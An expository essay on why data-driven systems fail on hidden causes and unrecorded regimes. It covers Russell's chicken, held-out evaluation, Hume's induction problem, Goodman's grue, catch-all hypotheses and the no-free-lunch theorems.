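# Blind spots of data-driven systems: hidden causes and conditions missing from the record

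## What learning from past data takes for granted

Data-driven systems such as credit scores, AI weather forecasts and language models derive their predictions from a record of past observations rather than from rules that someone wrote down. The record includes all the observations a system learns from, such as the training data of a machine learning model. A system can match its record almost perfectly and still go badly wrong in use because of blind spots, a problem older than computers. Nobody may have recorded a factor that influences the outcome, or conditions may arise that never occurred during the period the record covers.

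### Russell's chicken

The standard illustration comes from the chapter *On Induction* in the philosopher Bertrand Russell's *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912). A man feeds a chicken every day of its life and at last wrings its neck. Russell comments that the chicken would have benefited from "more refined views as to the uniformity of nature". The chicken had formed its expectation by habit, just as a horse expects to keep to its usual road and resists leaving it, which is another of Russell's examples.

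The chicken's record lacks the farmer's purpose, which brings about both the feeding and the killing. The chicken observes only a man and some food. The purpose is a hidden cause, meaning a factor that influences the outcome but is not among the recorded variables. The record also lacks the day of slaughter, because every observation comes from the weeks of fattening. The chicken has lived in only one regime, a set of background conditions under which one pattern of behaviour holds. These two gaps are separate, and more days of feeding would fill neither. A chicken with the histories of earlier flocks could expect to die at about the age they did, even if it had no idea why farmers keep chickens. Knowing the reason could also lead it to expect this without the histories.

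In *The Fabric of Reality* (1997), the physicist David Deutsch describes a farmer who starts to bring his chickens more food than usual. The chickens will probably go on being fed well if the farmer is fond of them, but they will soon be killed if he is fattening them for slaughter. The same observations support opposite predictions depending on the hidden cause, and Deutsch concludes that nobody can extrapolate observations without first having an explanation of them. The example does not support so strong a conclusion. A program can extrapolate the daily weight of the food by fitting a straight line, with no theory of farmers, but it needs some preference for straight lines over the countless other curves that pass through the same points. Whatever makes a learner prefer one continuation of the data to others that fit equally well is its inductive bias.

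Later writers turned the chicken into a turkey. In Alan Chalmers's textbook *What is this thing called Science?*, the turkey notes that food comes at 9 a.m., confirms this daily for several weeks, and dies on Christmas Eve. Chalmers attributes the example to Russell. Nassim Nicholas Taleb, an essayist and former trader, moved it to Thanksgiving in *One Thousand and One Days, or How Not to Be a Sucker*, a chapter of *The Black Swan* (2007). Taleb adds that the bird's confidence grows with every feeding, so it peaks when the danger is greatest. He also points out that the slaughter surprises the turkey but not the butcher, so the surprise depends on what the observer knows. In *The Fourth Quadrant* (2008), Taleb describes a friend who bought a package of subprime loans on the argument that "30 years of history show that the trade is safe". That history may have been accurate, but it contained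 no year like 2008.

### Fitting a model and scoring it

Machine learning follows much the same procedure as the chicken, with a check added. The record is a table in which each row is one case. Some columns hold the features x, which the model may use, and one column holds the label y, which it has to predict. For a chest X-ray, x is the image and y is whether the patient has pneumonia. The developer splits the rows into a training set and a held-out set. The model f is a function with many adjustable numbers, which a training algorithm changes step by step to lower the average loss ℓ on the training rows. The loss measures how far the prediction f(x) is from y. Low training loss alone is weak evidence that the model will predict new cases well, because a flexible enough model can memorise its training rows. So the developer stops adjusting the model and computes its average loss on the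 held-out rows. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls this split the "one simple trick" that machine learning depends on.

The trick works because of a theorem. Suppose that the n held-out cases come independently from one probability distribution P and played no part in training. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f(x_i),y_i\big)\right]=\mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P}\big[\ell\big(f(X),Y\big)\big]$$

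The left side is the held-out error averaged over all the held-out sets that P might have produced, and the right side is the model's expected error on a new case from P. A model with low error on a large held-out set will very probably have low error on new cases too, as long as those cases come independently from the same distribution. With 10,000 held-out cases and a loss between 0 and 1, the chance that the measured error differs from the true error by more than 0.02 is less than one in a thousand, by a standard bound called Hoeffding's inequality.

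Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, write that the inference requires held-out data independent of the model, independent draws from one identical distribution, and enough of them. A developer can keep the held-out rows away from training and count them, but Freiesleben and Zezulka call the assumption about the distribution "not directly testable". Someone with two samples can compare them and may find that they differ, but nobody has a sample of next year's cases. The University of Edinburgh's lecture notes *Training, Testing, and Evaluating Different Models* include the same condition with the formula, stating that the estimate is unbiased if the test items come from the distribution of interest.

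Learning from past data always requires some assumption about how new cases relate to old ones. Lecture slides from the University of British Columbia illustrate this with an adversary who creates the new cases by flipping every label in the training data, so a model that fits the training data perfectly gets every new case wrong. Ratti, in *Machine Learning and the Ethics of Induction*, identifies the assumption with the old uniformity principle, that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. Spelda and Stritecky, in *Human Induction in Machine Learning*, stress that people make this assumption, not the model. The model generalises from row to row, while its users separately infer that the place where they deploy it will resemble the test data, and on that basis enter into what Spelda and Stritecky call a contract with the machine. David Hume asked in the eighteenth century whether past experience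 could ever justify such an inference.

### Why held-out data share the gaps

The chicken could log 1,000 days, fit its rule on 800 of them chosen at random, and test it on the other 200. The rule "food comes every morning" would score 100 percent on both sets because the chicken was fed on all 1,000 days.

Suppose two models agree on every case that can occur under P and disagree only in some regime to which P gives probability zero. They have the same training error and the same held-out error, however many rows the record has, so no score computed from the record can favour one over the other, even if one is always right in the new regime and the other always wrong. The error rate in use can therefore be much higher than the held-out rate. If a model errs on 1 percent of held-out cases, and in use 5 percent of cases come from a new regime where it errs on 60 percent, its overall error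 rate is about 4 percent, four times the reported figure. Held-out testing also misses variables that nobody recorded, because the held-out rows have the same columns as the training rows.

A benchmark of children's chest X-rays shows the effect. *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims* (2026) reports that properties of the image files alone were nearly enough to separate normal from pneumonia images within the training pool. The same shortcut failed on the benchmark's official test split. A developer who tested only on images held out from the training pool would have seen an excellent score. The study then trained a classifier to tell whether an image came from the training pool or the test split. It reached an AUC of 0.697, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.503 after the collection labels were shuffled. For normal images alone, the AUC was 0.898.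 The two collections therefore differ, but the study could not establish why, because the published metadata do not describe how the images were acquired and selected.

Simulated data have the same weakness. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (2026) examines a benchmark for programs that plan an artificial economy. Its holdout worlds use fresh random numbers, but four of the five holdout families repeat training families and the fifth only multiplies demand. A planner can handle every new draw from these formulas and still fail when the economy's structure changes. The paper recommends holdouts with other supply networks, correlated breakdowns and rare disasters, some built by an independent team after the developers freeze their code.

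Held-out scores still have some value, because the ranking of models can hold under a modest change in the data even when the scores themselves fall. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe how Recht and colleagues rebuilt ImageNet, the best-known image classification benchmark, by imitating the original collection procedure. Models did about 11 to 14 percent worse on the new images, but their ranking stayed the same. However, repeating the same procedure is a mild test, and it gives little reason to trust the ranking under conditions that neither dataset contains.

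A training set that mirrors ordinary use is not always the best one to learn from. *Limitations of Using Identical Distributions for Training and Testing* (2025) proves that some classes of Boolean functions, rules with true-or-false inputs and outputs, can be learned from a suitable training distribution but may not be learnable when the training and test distributions are identical.

### Three kinds of gap

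The simplest gap is a variable that nobody recorded. Suppose a baker uses a model to predict bread sales from the weekday and the weather. On some Saturdays sales double because the local football club has a home match, but the baker's data doesn't include the matches. The model therefore treats the increase as random variation, and another hundred Saturdays of the same data would not enable it to predict which Saturdays will be busy.

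A hidden cause can look like chance in research too. In the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017, participants submitted 160 models to predict how the lives of American teenagers had turned out, using 12,942 features from a survey of 4,242 families. The best score for school grades was 0.19, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe follow-up interviews with 40 of the children and their families. One girl had done better than predicted thanks to a strong social network outside her immediate family, which the survey had not covered. The two researchers conclude that the low scores do not show that life outcomes are inherently unpredictable, partly because the survey lacked features like this one and its sample was small for so many features.

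A second kind of gap is a range of values missing from the record. A driver who has only driven between 5 and 30 °C finds that temperature hardly affects braking distance, but it has a large effect at −3 °C, when there is ice on the road. The driver's record included temperature, but only part of its range. The driver at least gets some warning of this gap, because the thermometer shows a temperature outside the range they have driven in.

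A mechanism that stayed constant throughout the record is the hardest to notice because it looks like a law. Russell mentions people who go abroad for the first time and can hardly believe that nobody understands their language. Speaking had always worked at home, where everyone shared their language, so they had never seen that it depended on this condition. Russell makes the same point about physics. "Unsupported bodies in air fall" is a good rule, but balloons are an exception. The laws of motion and gravitation cover both the falling stone and the rising balloon, but Russell warns that we can never be sure a law we have found has no exceptions.

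The obvious remedy is to vary the conditions. Chalmers points out that heating one metal bar repeatedly is poor evidence that all metals expand when heated; one should heat different metals, at different pressures. But the list of conditions to vary is endless, and we use prior knowledge to rule out irrelevant ones, such as the colour of the experimenter's socks. If that knowledge also rests on induction, it needs its own list of relevant conditions, and so on indefinitely. In practice people stop somewhere and miss any mechanism they did not think to vary.

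### Predicting and acting

Some gaps in a record matter only when someone tries to change an outcome. Falling air pressure moves the needle of a barometer and tends to bring rain. A logbook that lists needle positions and rainfall, but not air pressure, will show a strong correlation between them. Air pressure is then a hidden common cause, meaning an unrecorded cause that influences two recorded variables and so makes them correlate. The correlation is enough for forecasting rain, but moving the needle to "dry" by hand will not prevent it.

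An intervention, written do(X), means setting a variable from outside rather than observing its value. We can estimate how likely rain is when the needle is low directly from the logbook, but not how likely rain is if we push the needle low. That second probability depends on the causal structure, meaning which factors cause which others. The theory of causal models gives exact rules for when a record is enough to work it out.

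The same distinction applies to decisions based on a model's score. A school authority may know which pupils are likely to get poor grades without knowing whether tutoring would help them. Freiesleben and Zezulka therefore treat the decision as a separate step. They require the decision rule to serve the goal, treat groups fairly and cause no harmful side effects in the wider system, none of which follows from a valid score.

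Actions also change the data. A bank that uses a model to refuse loans never learns whether the refused applicants would have repaid, so its next record differs from its last. A distribution shift is any difference between the statistics of the record and those of the situations in which people use the system. In the mildest form, only the mix of inputs changes, as when a clinic starts to see older patients whose disease follows the same course as everyone else's. In a more dangerous form, the link between input and outcome changes, as when the same man comes to the henhouse at the same hour but does something else. Spelda and Stritecky add the case of adversaries who craft inputs to make the shift as large as possible. A single case is out-of-distribution if it is unlike anything the record makes probable.

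Many gaps do no harm for years. The baker's forecasts stay roughly as good as they were as long as the club keeps to its usual fixtures. The practical questions are when a missing cause or regime leads to error, whether someone with only the record can find out that it is missing, and what to do if they cannot.

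## Hume's problem of induction and Goodman's riddle

The Scottish philosopher David Hume asked what reasoning leads people from the cases they have observed to cases they have not, and concluded that none does. Philosophers call the difficulty of escaping this conclusion the problem of induction. Hume made the argument in *Of the inference from the impression to the idea*, a section of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), and gave a shorter version in *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding*, section 4 of *An Enquiry concerning Human Understanding* (1748).

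### The argument in steps

Hume's main example is bread. All the bread of a certain appearance that a person has eaten has nourished them, so they expect the next loaf to do the same. With small simplifications, the reconstruction in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* runs as follows:

1. People infer from "every observed A has been B" that the next A will be B.
2. This inference assumes the uniformity principle, that unobserved cases resemble observed ones.
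3. An argument for the principle must rest either on logic and concepts alone or on experience.
4. Logic and concepts alone can establish only what nobody could deny without contradiction, and anyone can deny the uniformity principle without contradiction.
5. Every argument from experience already assumes the uniformity principle, so using one to support the principle is circular.
6. Therefore no argument supports the principle, and no chain of reasoning leads from the observed cases to the prediction.

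Hume argues that logic alone cannot prove that the future will resemble the past. He imagines something that falls from the clouds and resembles snow in every other way, but tastes of salt or feels like fire. Nobody has met such a thing, but the description contains no contradiction. Experience cannot prove the principle either, because the success of past predictions is evidence about tomorrow only if tomorrow will resemble the past.

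Hume also asks how a hundred observations can justify a conclusion that a single observation cannot, when the hundred are "nowise different from that single one". A partial answer from statistics is that a hundred independent draws from one distribution estimate its frequencies more precisely than a single draw, but this answer relies on the same untestable assumption as held-out testing.

Hume thought that people predict from custom, or habit. A child who has burned a hand in a candle flame keeps away from the next candle without any argument, and Hume thought that adults do the same. He did not advise anyone to stop predicting, and wrote, "As an agent, I am quite satisfied in the point." Most readers have taken him to deny that induction is justified, but Don Garrett and David Owen take him to be describing how the mind works. Russell thought that if the problem has no solution, "there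 is no intellectual difference between sanity and insanity". Philosophers including John Norton and Gerhard Schurz have since proposed answers.

### Secret powers

The bread example contains the closest classical statement of the hidden-cause problem. Hume notes that our senses inform us of the colour, weight and consistence of bread, but that neither sense nor reason reveals the qualities that make it nourishing. He calls these unobserved qualities "secret powers". In modern notation, an outcome y depends on visible features x and a hidden cause u:

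$$y=g(x,u)$$

Suppose u had the same value, u₀, on every occasion in the record. The record then contains only pairs of x and g(x, u₀). A learner can work out without error how y depends on x and still know nothing about how y depends on u. If u later takes another value, the learner's predictions may fail, and x will not show that u has changed. Hume describes this possibility when he writes that the secret nature of bodies "may change, without any change in their sensible qualities".

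The *Treatise* distinguishes two ways this can happen. A new object may look like the old ones but have a different power from the start. Someone who has eaten sound rye bread for years may buy a loaf that looks much the same but is contaminated with ergot, a poisonous fungus that grows on rye. An object may also lose its power over time while looking the same, as a smoke alarm does when its sensor wears out. Hume argues that past experience can show at most that a particular object had a power at a particular moment.

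Hume also considers the reply that bread could not have nourished anyone without some power to nourish, and that whatever has that power must nourish, so the past effect seems to guarantee the future one. He answers that the power does not lie in the visible qualities, which are all we have to go on when we meet the next loaf. If someone then says that in our experience similar powers have always gone with similar appearances, Hume asks why that experience should extend to new cases, and the exchange can continue without end. He grants the existence of powers here only for the sake of argument. In a footnote in the *Enquiry*, he warns that he is using "power" in a loose and popular sense, and in the *Treatise* he goes on to question whether we have any clear idea of power.

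Hume thought that the ultimate causes of things are "totally shut up from human curiosity", but many of the causes missing from a forecaster's records can be measured. Chemists can measure the starch and protein in bread, and a mill can test its rye for ergot. Hume could reply that these measurements reveal only more qualities, whose own powers remain secret, and he did say that the most perfect natural philosophy "only staves off our ignorance a little longer". A miller would still want the ergot test, because it records one dangerous cause that would otherwise be missed.

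Hume observes that a hidden change "happens sometimes, and with regard to some objects", and asks why it might not always happen, with all objects. Anyone deciding whether to trust a particular system needs to know which objects change and when. Hume's argument cannot settle this, because it applies equally to inductions that succeed. Relying on an astronomer's table of eclipses assumes uniformity just as much as relying on the thirty years of loan history that reassured Taleb's friend. The eclipses arrive on schedule but the loans defaulted, and explaining that difference requires something other than Hume's argument, such as what astronomers know about orbits.

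### Green and grue

The uniformity principle is also vague. Nature is not uniform in every respect, and people do not expect it to be. Hume remarks that nothing is so alike as eggs, yet nobody expects them all to taste the same. A learner therefore needs to know which similarities to carry over to new cases.

Nelson Goodman, an American philosopher, showed in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) that the observations cannot settle this. He invented the word "grue", which he defined using a future time t, say the start of 2030. A thing is grue if someone examines it before t and it is green, or if nobody examines it before t and it is blue. *Goodman's original definition of grue* gives the exact wording in the book's various editions. If jewellers have examined 1,000 emeralds by the end of 2029 and found every one green, then every one is also grue. The observations therefore fit both the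 hypothesis that all emeralds are green and the hypothesis that all emeralds are grue.

| Hypothesis | The 1,000 emeralds examined before 2030 | An emerald first examined in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| All emeralds are green | Green | Green |
| All emeralds are grue | Green | Blue |

Probability theory does not break the tie. Call the observations E. By Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating probabilities on evidence, the odds between the hypotheses after seeing E are

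$$\frac{P(\text{green}\mid E)}{P(\text{grue}\mid E)}=\frac{P(\text{green})}{P(\text{grue})}\times\frac{P(E\mid\text{green})}{P(E\mid\text{grue})}$$

Both hypotheses imply that every emerald examined before 2030 is green, so the last fraction equals 1 and the odds do not change. Anyone who considers "green" a million times more probable than "grue" after examining a thousand emeralds must have thought so before examining the first one, and that preference is an inductive bias.

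Goodman showed that the same observations can support almost any prediction. He defined "grund" to apply to green things examined before a time t, say 2030, and to round things not examined before then. The green emeralds examined so far support the hypothesis that all emeralds are grund, which implies that emeralds first examined after 2030 will be round.

Grue only partly resembles a mechanism that switches at a boundary nobody has yet crossed. Goodman pointed out that his definition does not require anything to change colour. If all emeralds are grue, the ones examined before t are green and the rest have been blue all along, so the examined emeralds are an unrepresentative sample. Elsewhere he applied the word to moments in a thing's existence, and in that version an emerald that stays grue does turn from green to blue at t.

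Old computer programs that stored years as two digits were a real case of the second sort. To find the age of someone born in 1960, a program subtracted 60 from the last two digits of the current year, which gave 39 in 1999 (99 − 60) and −60 in 2000 (00 − 60). A log of its output up to December 1999 fitted "this program gives correct ages" and "this program gives correct ages until the end of 1999" equally well. A programmer who read the code could see in advance that it would fail in 2000.

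### Entrenchment and the choice of language

Goodman's own answer was that we should project the predicates that people have successfully projected before. "Green" has featured in many past predictions and "grue" in none, so "green" is better entrenched, and we should prefer "all emeralds are green". This describes fairly well how people choose between predicates. As a justification, it faces Hume's problem again, since it relies on a predicate's past success to support its future use. It also leads to the wrong conclusion about the two-digit program, because "gives correct ages" was the much better entrenched description in 1999.

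Many readers have wanted to exclude grue because its definition mentions a date, but Goodman replied that whether a definition needs a date depends on which words one starts from. Let "bleen" apply to blue things that someone examines before 2030 and to green things that nobody examines before then. A person who learned "grue" and "bleen" as a child would need a date to define "green", since a green thing is grue if someone examines it before 2030 and bleen otherwise. Hilary Putnam likewise argued that whether a predicate is time-dependent is relative to one's language, so pure logic cannot tell natural predicates from artificial ones.

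Richard Swinburne found an asymmetry between "green" and "grue" that does not depend on how they are defined. A person can see that a stone is green without knowing the date, but has to know the date, or whether someone had already examined the stone, to tell that it is grue. He recommended projecting the predicate that we can apply without this extra information. This advice suits emeralds, but it would have been poor advice for the two-digit program, where the date mattered.

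The columns of a data table limit the rules a learner can express, much as a vocabulary does. A model whose table has no date column cannot express the grue rule, so it will keep predicting green even if that rule is true. Adding the column makes the rule expressible but no more credible, and the model could equally place the switch in 2031 or 2050. Goodman's riddle therefore comes closer than Hume's argument to explaining particular failures, because it concerns the hypotheses a learner can represent and its preferences among them, which differ between systems. But the riddle does not show whether there is a boundary or where it lies. To determine that, someone has to know about the mechanism, as the programmer did.

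### Hypotheses nobody has thought of

Goodman's grue hypothesis has already been stated. In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), the philosopher of science Kyle Stanford is concerned with what he calls unconceived alternatives, serious hypotheses that nobody has yet written down. The physicist Pierre Duhem had raised this worry earlier. He noted that an experiment might refute the theory that light is a swarm of projectiles without proving that light is a wave in a medium, and asked, "Is it forbidden to be anything else at all?" Physicists later settled on a quantum theory that matches neither description.

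Stanford argues from the history of science and summarises his case in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*. Mechanics passed from Aristotle's theory to Descartes's, then to Newton's and on to the contemporary one. At each stage, the evidence for the accepted theory also strongly supported the later theories that would replace it, which nobody had yet conceived. Stanford argues that this pattern recurs in virtually every scientific field, so today's theories probably have well-supported rivals that nobody has thought of. He calls this a "New Induction" over the history of science. *Should a Historically Motivated Anti-Realist Be a Stanfordite?*, a critical paper, quotes his diagnosis that our cognitive faculties are "not well-suited to exhausting" the serious possibilities.

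André Kukla gave recipes for constructing an artificial rival to any theory T. One such rival, which resembles grue, is the hypothesis that the world obeys T only when someone is observing it. Stanford dismisses these recipes because they threaten every belief equally, as Descartes's deceiving demon does, and so reveal no special weakness in science. He bases his own argument on the track record of actual theorists, and he concedes that history can supply only fallible evidence for it.

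Philip Kitcher expressed a common impatience with merely possible rivals: "give us a rival explanation, and we'll consider whether it is sufficiently serious." The demand is reasonable when someone offers only a bare possibility. But Stanford describes a history in which people who made the same demand would repeatedly have been wrong, because there was a rival that nobody could yet produce.

The main reply to Stanford is that scientists today search the possible theories better than their predecessors did. There are far more scientists now, and they have better instruments, stricter methods and computers that can examine many candidate theories. If so, the failures of seventeenth-century physicists are weak evidence about physicists now. Stanford has answered that professional training, peer review and large research grants may make modern scientists more conservative about fundamental theory.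 In effect, the two sides disagree about whether science has changed so much that its historical record no longer applies. The reply to Stanford looks strongest in fields where people can list the candidate theories systematically and test them quickly, and weaker for theories about the deep past or the very small.

Most data-driven systems raise a more ordinary version of the problem. The baker whose forecasts missed the football matches lacked a hypothesis that many people in town could have suggested. Stanford's history doesn't show how often bakers' forecasts fail, but we can still ask his question about a particular forecast and look for serious possibilities that nobody has considered. Asking people who know the shop and the street is an easy way to look for them, though it won't reveal a possibility that nobody anywhere has conceived.

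### The catch-all hypothesis

Bayesian reasoning requires a list of hypotheses whose probabilities add up to 1. In an exchange from 1962 reproduced in *G.A. Barnard* (2015), the statistician George Barnard objected that nobody can ever list all the possible hypotheses. Leonard Savage replied that one can always complete the list by adding "something else". Philosophers call this last entry the catch-all hypothesis. With explicit hypotheses H₁ to Hₙ and a catch-all C, Bayes' theorem becomes

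$$P(H_i\mid E)=\frac{P(H_i)\,P(E\mid H_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}P(H_j)\,P(E\mid H_j)+P(C)\,P(E\mid C)}$$

The last term, P(E | C), is the probability of the evidence if none of the listed hypotheses is true. Computing it requires averaging over all the unlisted hypotheses, weighted by how probable each one is, which nobody can do without first listing them.

*New Theory about Old Evidence* (Wenmackers and Romeijn, 2016) gives an example that shows how much depends on this term. A food inspector tests five dishes from a restaurant for salmonella. She assumes each dish has a 1 percent chance of infection if the kitchen takes the proper precautions and a 20 percent chance if it does not. All five tests are positive. The probability of that result is 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion, for a careful kitchen and 0.2⁵, about three in 10,000, for a careless one. If she first thought the two equally likely, she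 should now be more than 99.9999 percent sure that the kitchen is careless.

Then it occurs to her that the test strips may be contaminated, which would make every result positive. Suppose she would have given contamination a probability of 1 percent at the start and divided the rest equally between the other two explanations. After five positive tests, contamination has a probability of about 98 percent and the careless kitchen less than 2 percent. Her earlier near-certainty depended on a list of explanations that left out contamination.

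A catch-all hypothesis would have reminded her that the list might be incomplete, but it could not have given her a definite probability. If she reserves 10 percent for "something else" and splits the rest equally, the final probability of a careless kitchen ranges from 0.14 percent, if P(E | C), the probability of the evidence given the catch-all, is 1, to more than 99.9999 percent, if it is 0. Wenmackers and Romeijn point out that the catch-all has no content beyond "none of the explicitly formulated hypotheses", so she has no basis for choosing a value in between.

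Abner Shimony recommended giving the catch-all a fairly high initial probability, because experience shows that science is difficult, although he preferred not to attach a number to it. *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* explains that ruling out every known rival does not justify accepting the remaining theory if there are probably plausible rivals nobody has formulated. Wesley Salmon, in *Rationality and Objectivity in Science*, sought to avoid the catch-all by comparing explicit theories only with each other. The denominator, which includes the catch-all, cancels out in a ratio of two probabilities. The inspector can say that a careless kitchen is 3.2 million times more probable than a careful one, and this remains correct whatever else might be true. But she learns only which of the two explanations is better, and in this case both may be wrong.

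Wenmackers and Romeijn instead use a set of probability functions rather than one, and add a rule for when a new hypothesis appears. The reasoner splits the catch-all into the new hypothesis and a smaller catch-all, keeping the relative probabilities of the old hypotheses unchanged. John Earman had objected that, under an earlier version of this idea, each new theory would receive a smaller share of the probability than the one before. Chloé de Canson, in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, argues that no such repair is needed, because the standard case against catch-all propositions fails and ordinary Bayesianism can treat a new hypothesis as a finer distinction within possibilities the reasoner already had. Both accounts describe how the inspector can proceed once she has thought of the strips, but neither would have led her to think of them.

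She did have good reason to look for a missing explanation, because both of her hypotheses fitted the evidence badly. Even a careless kitchen should produce five infected dishes out of five only about three times in 10,000. Goodman's example has no such poor fit, since "all emeralds are green" fits every observation before 2030 perfectly. The chicken's expectation of breakfast also fitted its past observations perfectly.

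## The no-free-lunch theorems and the replies to inductive scepticism

In the 1990s David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer proved the no-free-lunch theorems, a family of results about learning algorithms that look like Hume's argument in mathematical form. Schaffer called his version a "conservation law for generalization performance", because whatever an algorithm gains in some situations it loses in others. The philosopher Gerhard Schurz (2016), in *No Free Lunch Theorem, Inductive Skepticism, and the Optimality of Meta-Induction*, describes the theorem as a "radicalized version of Hume's induction skepticism". Whether that description fits depends on how one averages an algorithm's performance across situations.

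### The oatmeal calculation

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, explain the idea with a breakfast example. On each of three mornings, someone gets a bowl of oatmeal and predicts whether it will be tasty (T) or not (N), based only on how any earlier bowls tasted. There are 2³ = 8 possible histories. A learning algorithm here is a rule that gives a prediction for each of the seven pasts that can precede a bowl (no bowls yet, T, N, TT, TN, NT and NN), so there are 2⁷ = 128 possible algorithms.

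The table shows how many mistakes three of them make. The last two guess "tasty" on the first morning, when there is no previous day to go by.

| History | "Always tasty" | "Same as yesterday" | "Opposite of yesterday" |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTT | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| TTN | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| TNT | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| TNN | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| NTT | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| NTN | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| NNT | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| NNN | 3 | 1 | 3 |

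Each algorithm makes no errors in one history, gets a third of its predictions wrong in three, two thirds wrong in three, and all of them wrong in one. The other 125 algorithms have the same totals, because whatever a rule predicts on a given morning, half of the histories that share the past so far will prove it right and half will prove it wrong. The average error is therefore

$$\frac{1\times 0+3\times\tfrac13+3\times\tfrac23+1\times 1}{8}=\frac12$$

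which is what a coin would achieve.

Wolpert and Schaffer worked with classification, where an algorithm learns to label cases from their features. Suppose each bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not. That makes eight kinds of bowl and 2⁸ = 256 ways of labelling them tasty or not. An algorithm that has seen the labels of six kinds must guess the other two, and four labellings still fit what it has seen. Its guesses are both right under one of them, half right under two and both wrong under one. In the general theorem, P is the probability distribution that produces the cases and their labels, S is a training sample of n cases from P, and A(S) is the classifier that algorithm A returns. With two possible labels, and fewer training cases than possible inputs,

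$$\mathbb{E}_{P\sim U}\;\mathbb{E}_{S\sim P^{n}}\big[L_{P\setminus S}(A(S))\big]=\frac12$$

Here L with the subscript P∖S is the error rate on cases outside the training sample, and U gives equal probability to every way P could label the inputs. Leaving out the training cases makes little difference in practice. Sterkenburg and Grünwald calculate that, with 40 yes-or-no features, evenly distributed inputs and fewer than a million training cases, leaving them out changes the expected error by less than about one in a million.

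### The assumption behind the average

The result depends on U. After two tasty bowls, only the histories TTT and TTN remain, and if they have equal weight, the third bowl is as likely to be tasty as not. The same would be true after a hundred tasty bowls. Anyone who weights all histories equally has assumed in advance that past bowls carry no information about future ones. Sterkenburg and Grünwald quote a 1995 analysis by Rao and colleagues, who called this "a uniformly random universe, in which learning is impossible". Unsurprisingly, all algorithms do equally badly there.

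Wolpert (2021), in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, rejects this diagnosis. He regards the even average as a mathematical tool for comparing algorithms, not as a claim about what the world is like or what anyone should believe. Another of his theorems shows that the algorithms still come out equal when the average is taken over all possible weightings of the histories instead of over the histories themselves. So the objection that the real world is not uniform does not by itself give a reason to prefer any particular algorithm.

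Schurz (2023), in *Meta-induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem*, answers that this moves the assumption up a level without removing it. Averaging evenly over every way of weighting the eight breakfast histories gives each history a weight of one eighth again. Sterkenburg and Grünwald make a similar objection and add that Wolpert needs to justify the even weighting and has not done so. Wolpert is right that "the world is regular" is too vague to select an algorithm. But equal counts show that algorithms have equal merit only if one already assumes that the histories are equally probable, and Wolpert wrote in 1996 that he was not claiming that algorithms are equivalent in practice.

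### Why every learner needs an inductive bias

The claim that all algorithms are equally good therefore lacks support. Sterkenburg and Grünwald defend a more modest claim that requires no weighting. Every algorithm that works from data alone does badly in some situation where another such algorithm does well. In the breakfast example, "always tasty" is wrong every time on NNN, while "never tasty" makes no mistakes. A textbook theorem by Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David gives a version for classification. If the sample covers at most half of the possible inputs, every algorithm has an expected error above a quarter in some situation where a different algorithm would make no errors.

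An algorithm that works from data alone must therefore have an inductive bias, which determines where it succeeds. The bias can come from the choice of columns in the data table, the class of rules the algorithm can choose from, a prior probability, or the training procedure. Transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, have succeeded with text, images and physical data. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026) attributes this success to biases that happen to fit the problems people care about. The bias is also hard to locate in large neural networks. Sterkenburg and Grünwald note that such a network can represent almost any continuous function, so the choice of network rules out very little. Much of the bias comes from the training algorithm, which tends to settle on comparatively simple solutions among the many that fit the data perfectly.

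Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, prove that trying to learn the right bias from earlier problems only repeats the difficulty, because one can treat each earlier problem as a single data point and count the possible continuations as before. They illustrate this with a model of evolution. Each creature in an infinite population computes some function that turns a whole number from 0 to 18 into a number in the same range. Every day brings one input, and only creatures that give the correct output survive. If the initial population contains all possible functions in equal proportion, the survivors of three days do no better than chance on a new input on the fourth. Selection improves later performance only if the initial population was already uneven in a helpful way.

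Philosophers and computer scientists have offered several ways to justify induction despite all this. Another breakfast example shows how much each would help with a blind spot. One cook makes a diner's oatmeal for 60 mornings, and it is always tasty. On the 61st, a new cook takes over and burns it. The diner's notes list the taste of each bowl but not who cooked it, so the cook is a hidden cause, and the new cook's arrival begins a regime that the record does not contain.

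### Justification relative to a model

Sterkenburg and Grünwald's own reply is that many standard algorithms do not work from data alone. The user also supplies a model, meaning here a set of candidate rules or a prior probability over hypotheses, and the bias lies in that choice. One can then ask whether the algorithm makes good use of the model it gets. The simplest case is empirical risk minimisation, which takes a set F of candidate rules and picks the one with the fewest errors on n training cases. If the cases come independently from one distribution, and L(f) is the error rate of rule f under that distribution, then

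$$\mathbb{E}\big[L(\hat f)\big]\le\min_{f\in F}L(f)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln|F|}{2n}}$$

where f̂ is the chosen rule and |F| is the number of candidates. With 1,000 candidates and 10,000 cases, the last term is about 0.019, so the expected error is within two percentage points of the best that any candidate could achieve.

Cross-validation chooses the algorithm with the lowest error on held-out data, and anti-cross-validation chooses the one with the highest. Wolpert argues that under some weightings of the possible situations, anti-cross-validation does better than chance and cross-validation does worse. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that, with enough data for the number of algorithms on offer, cross-validation approaches the best of them and anti-cross-validation approaches the worst. They also examine empirical risk minimisation, where, if the bound is tight, the perverse version can come out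 ahead only when even the best rule in the model class F is barely better than guessing.

The main objection is that someone still has to justify the model. Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept this, and say that anyone who pursues the question leaves machine learning and returns to the general problem of induction. Their guarantee also assumes that the cases come from one unchanging distribution.

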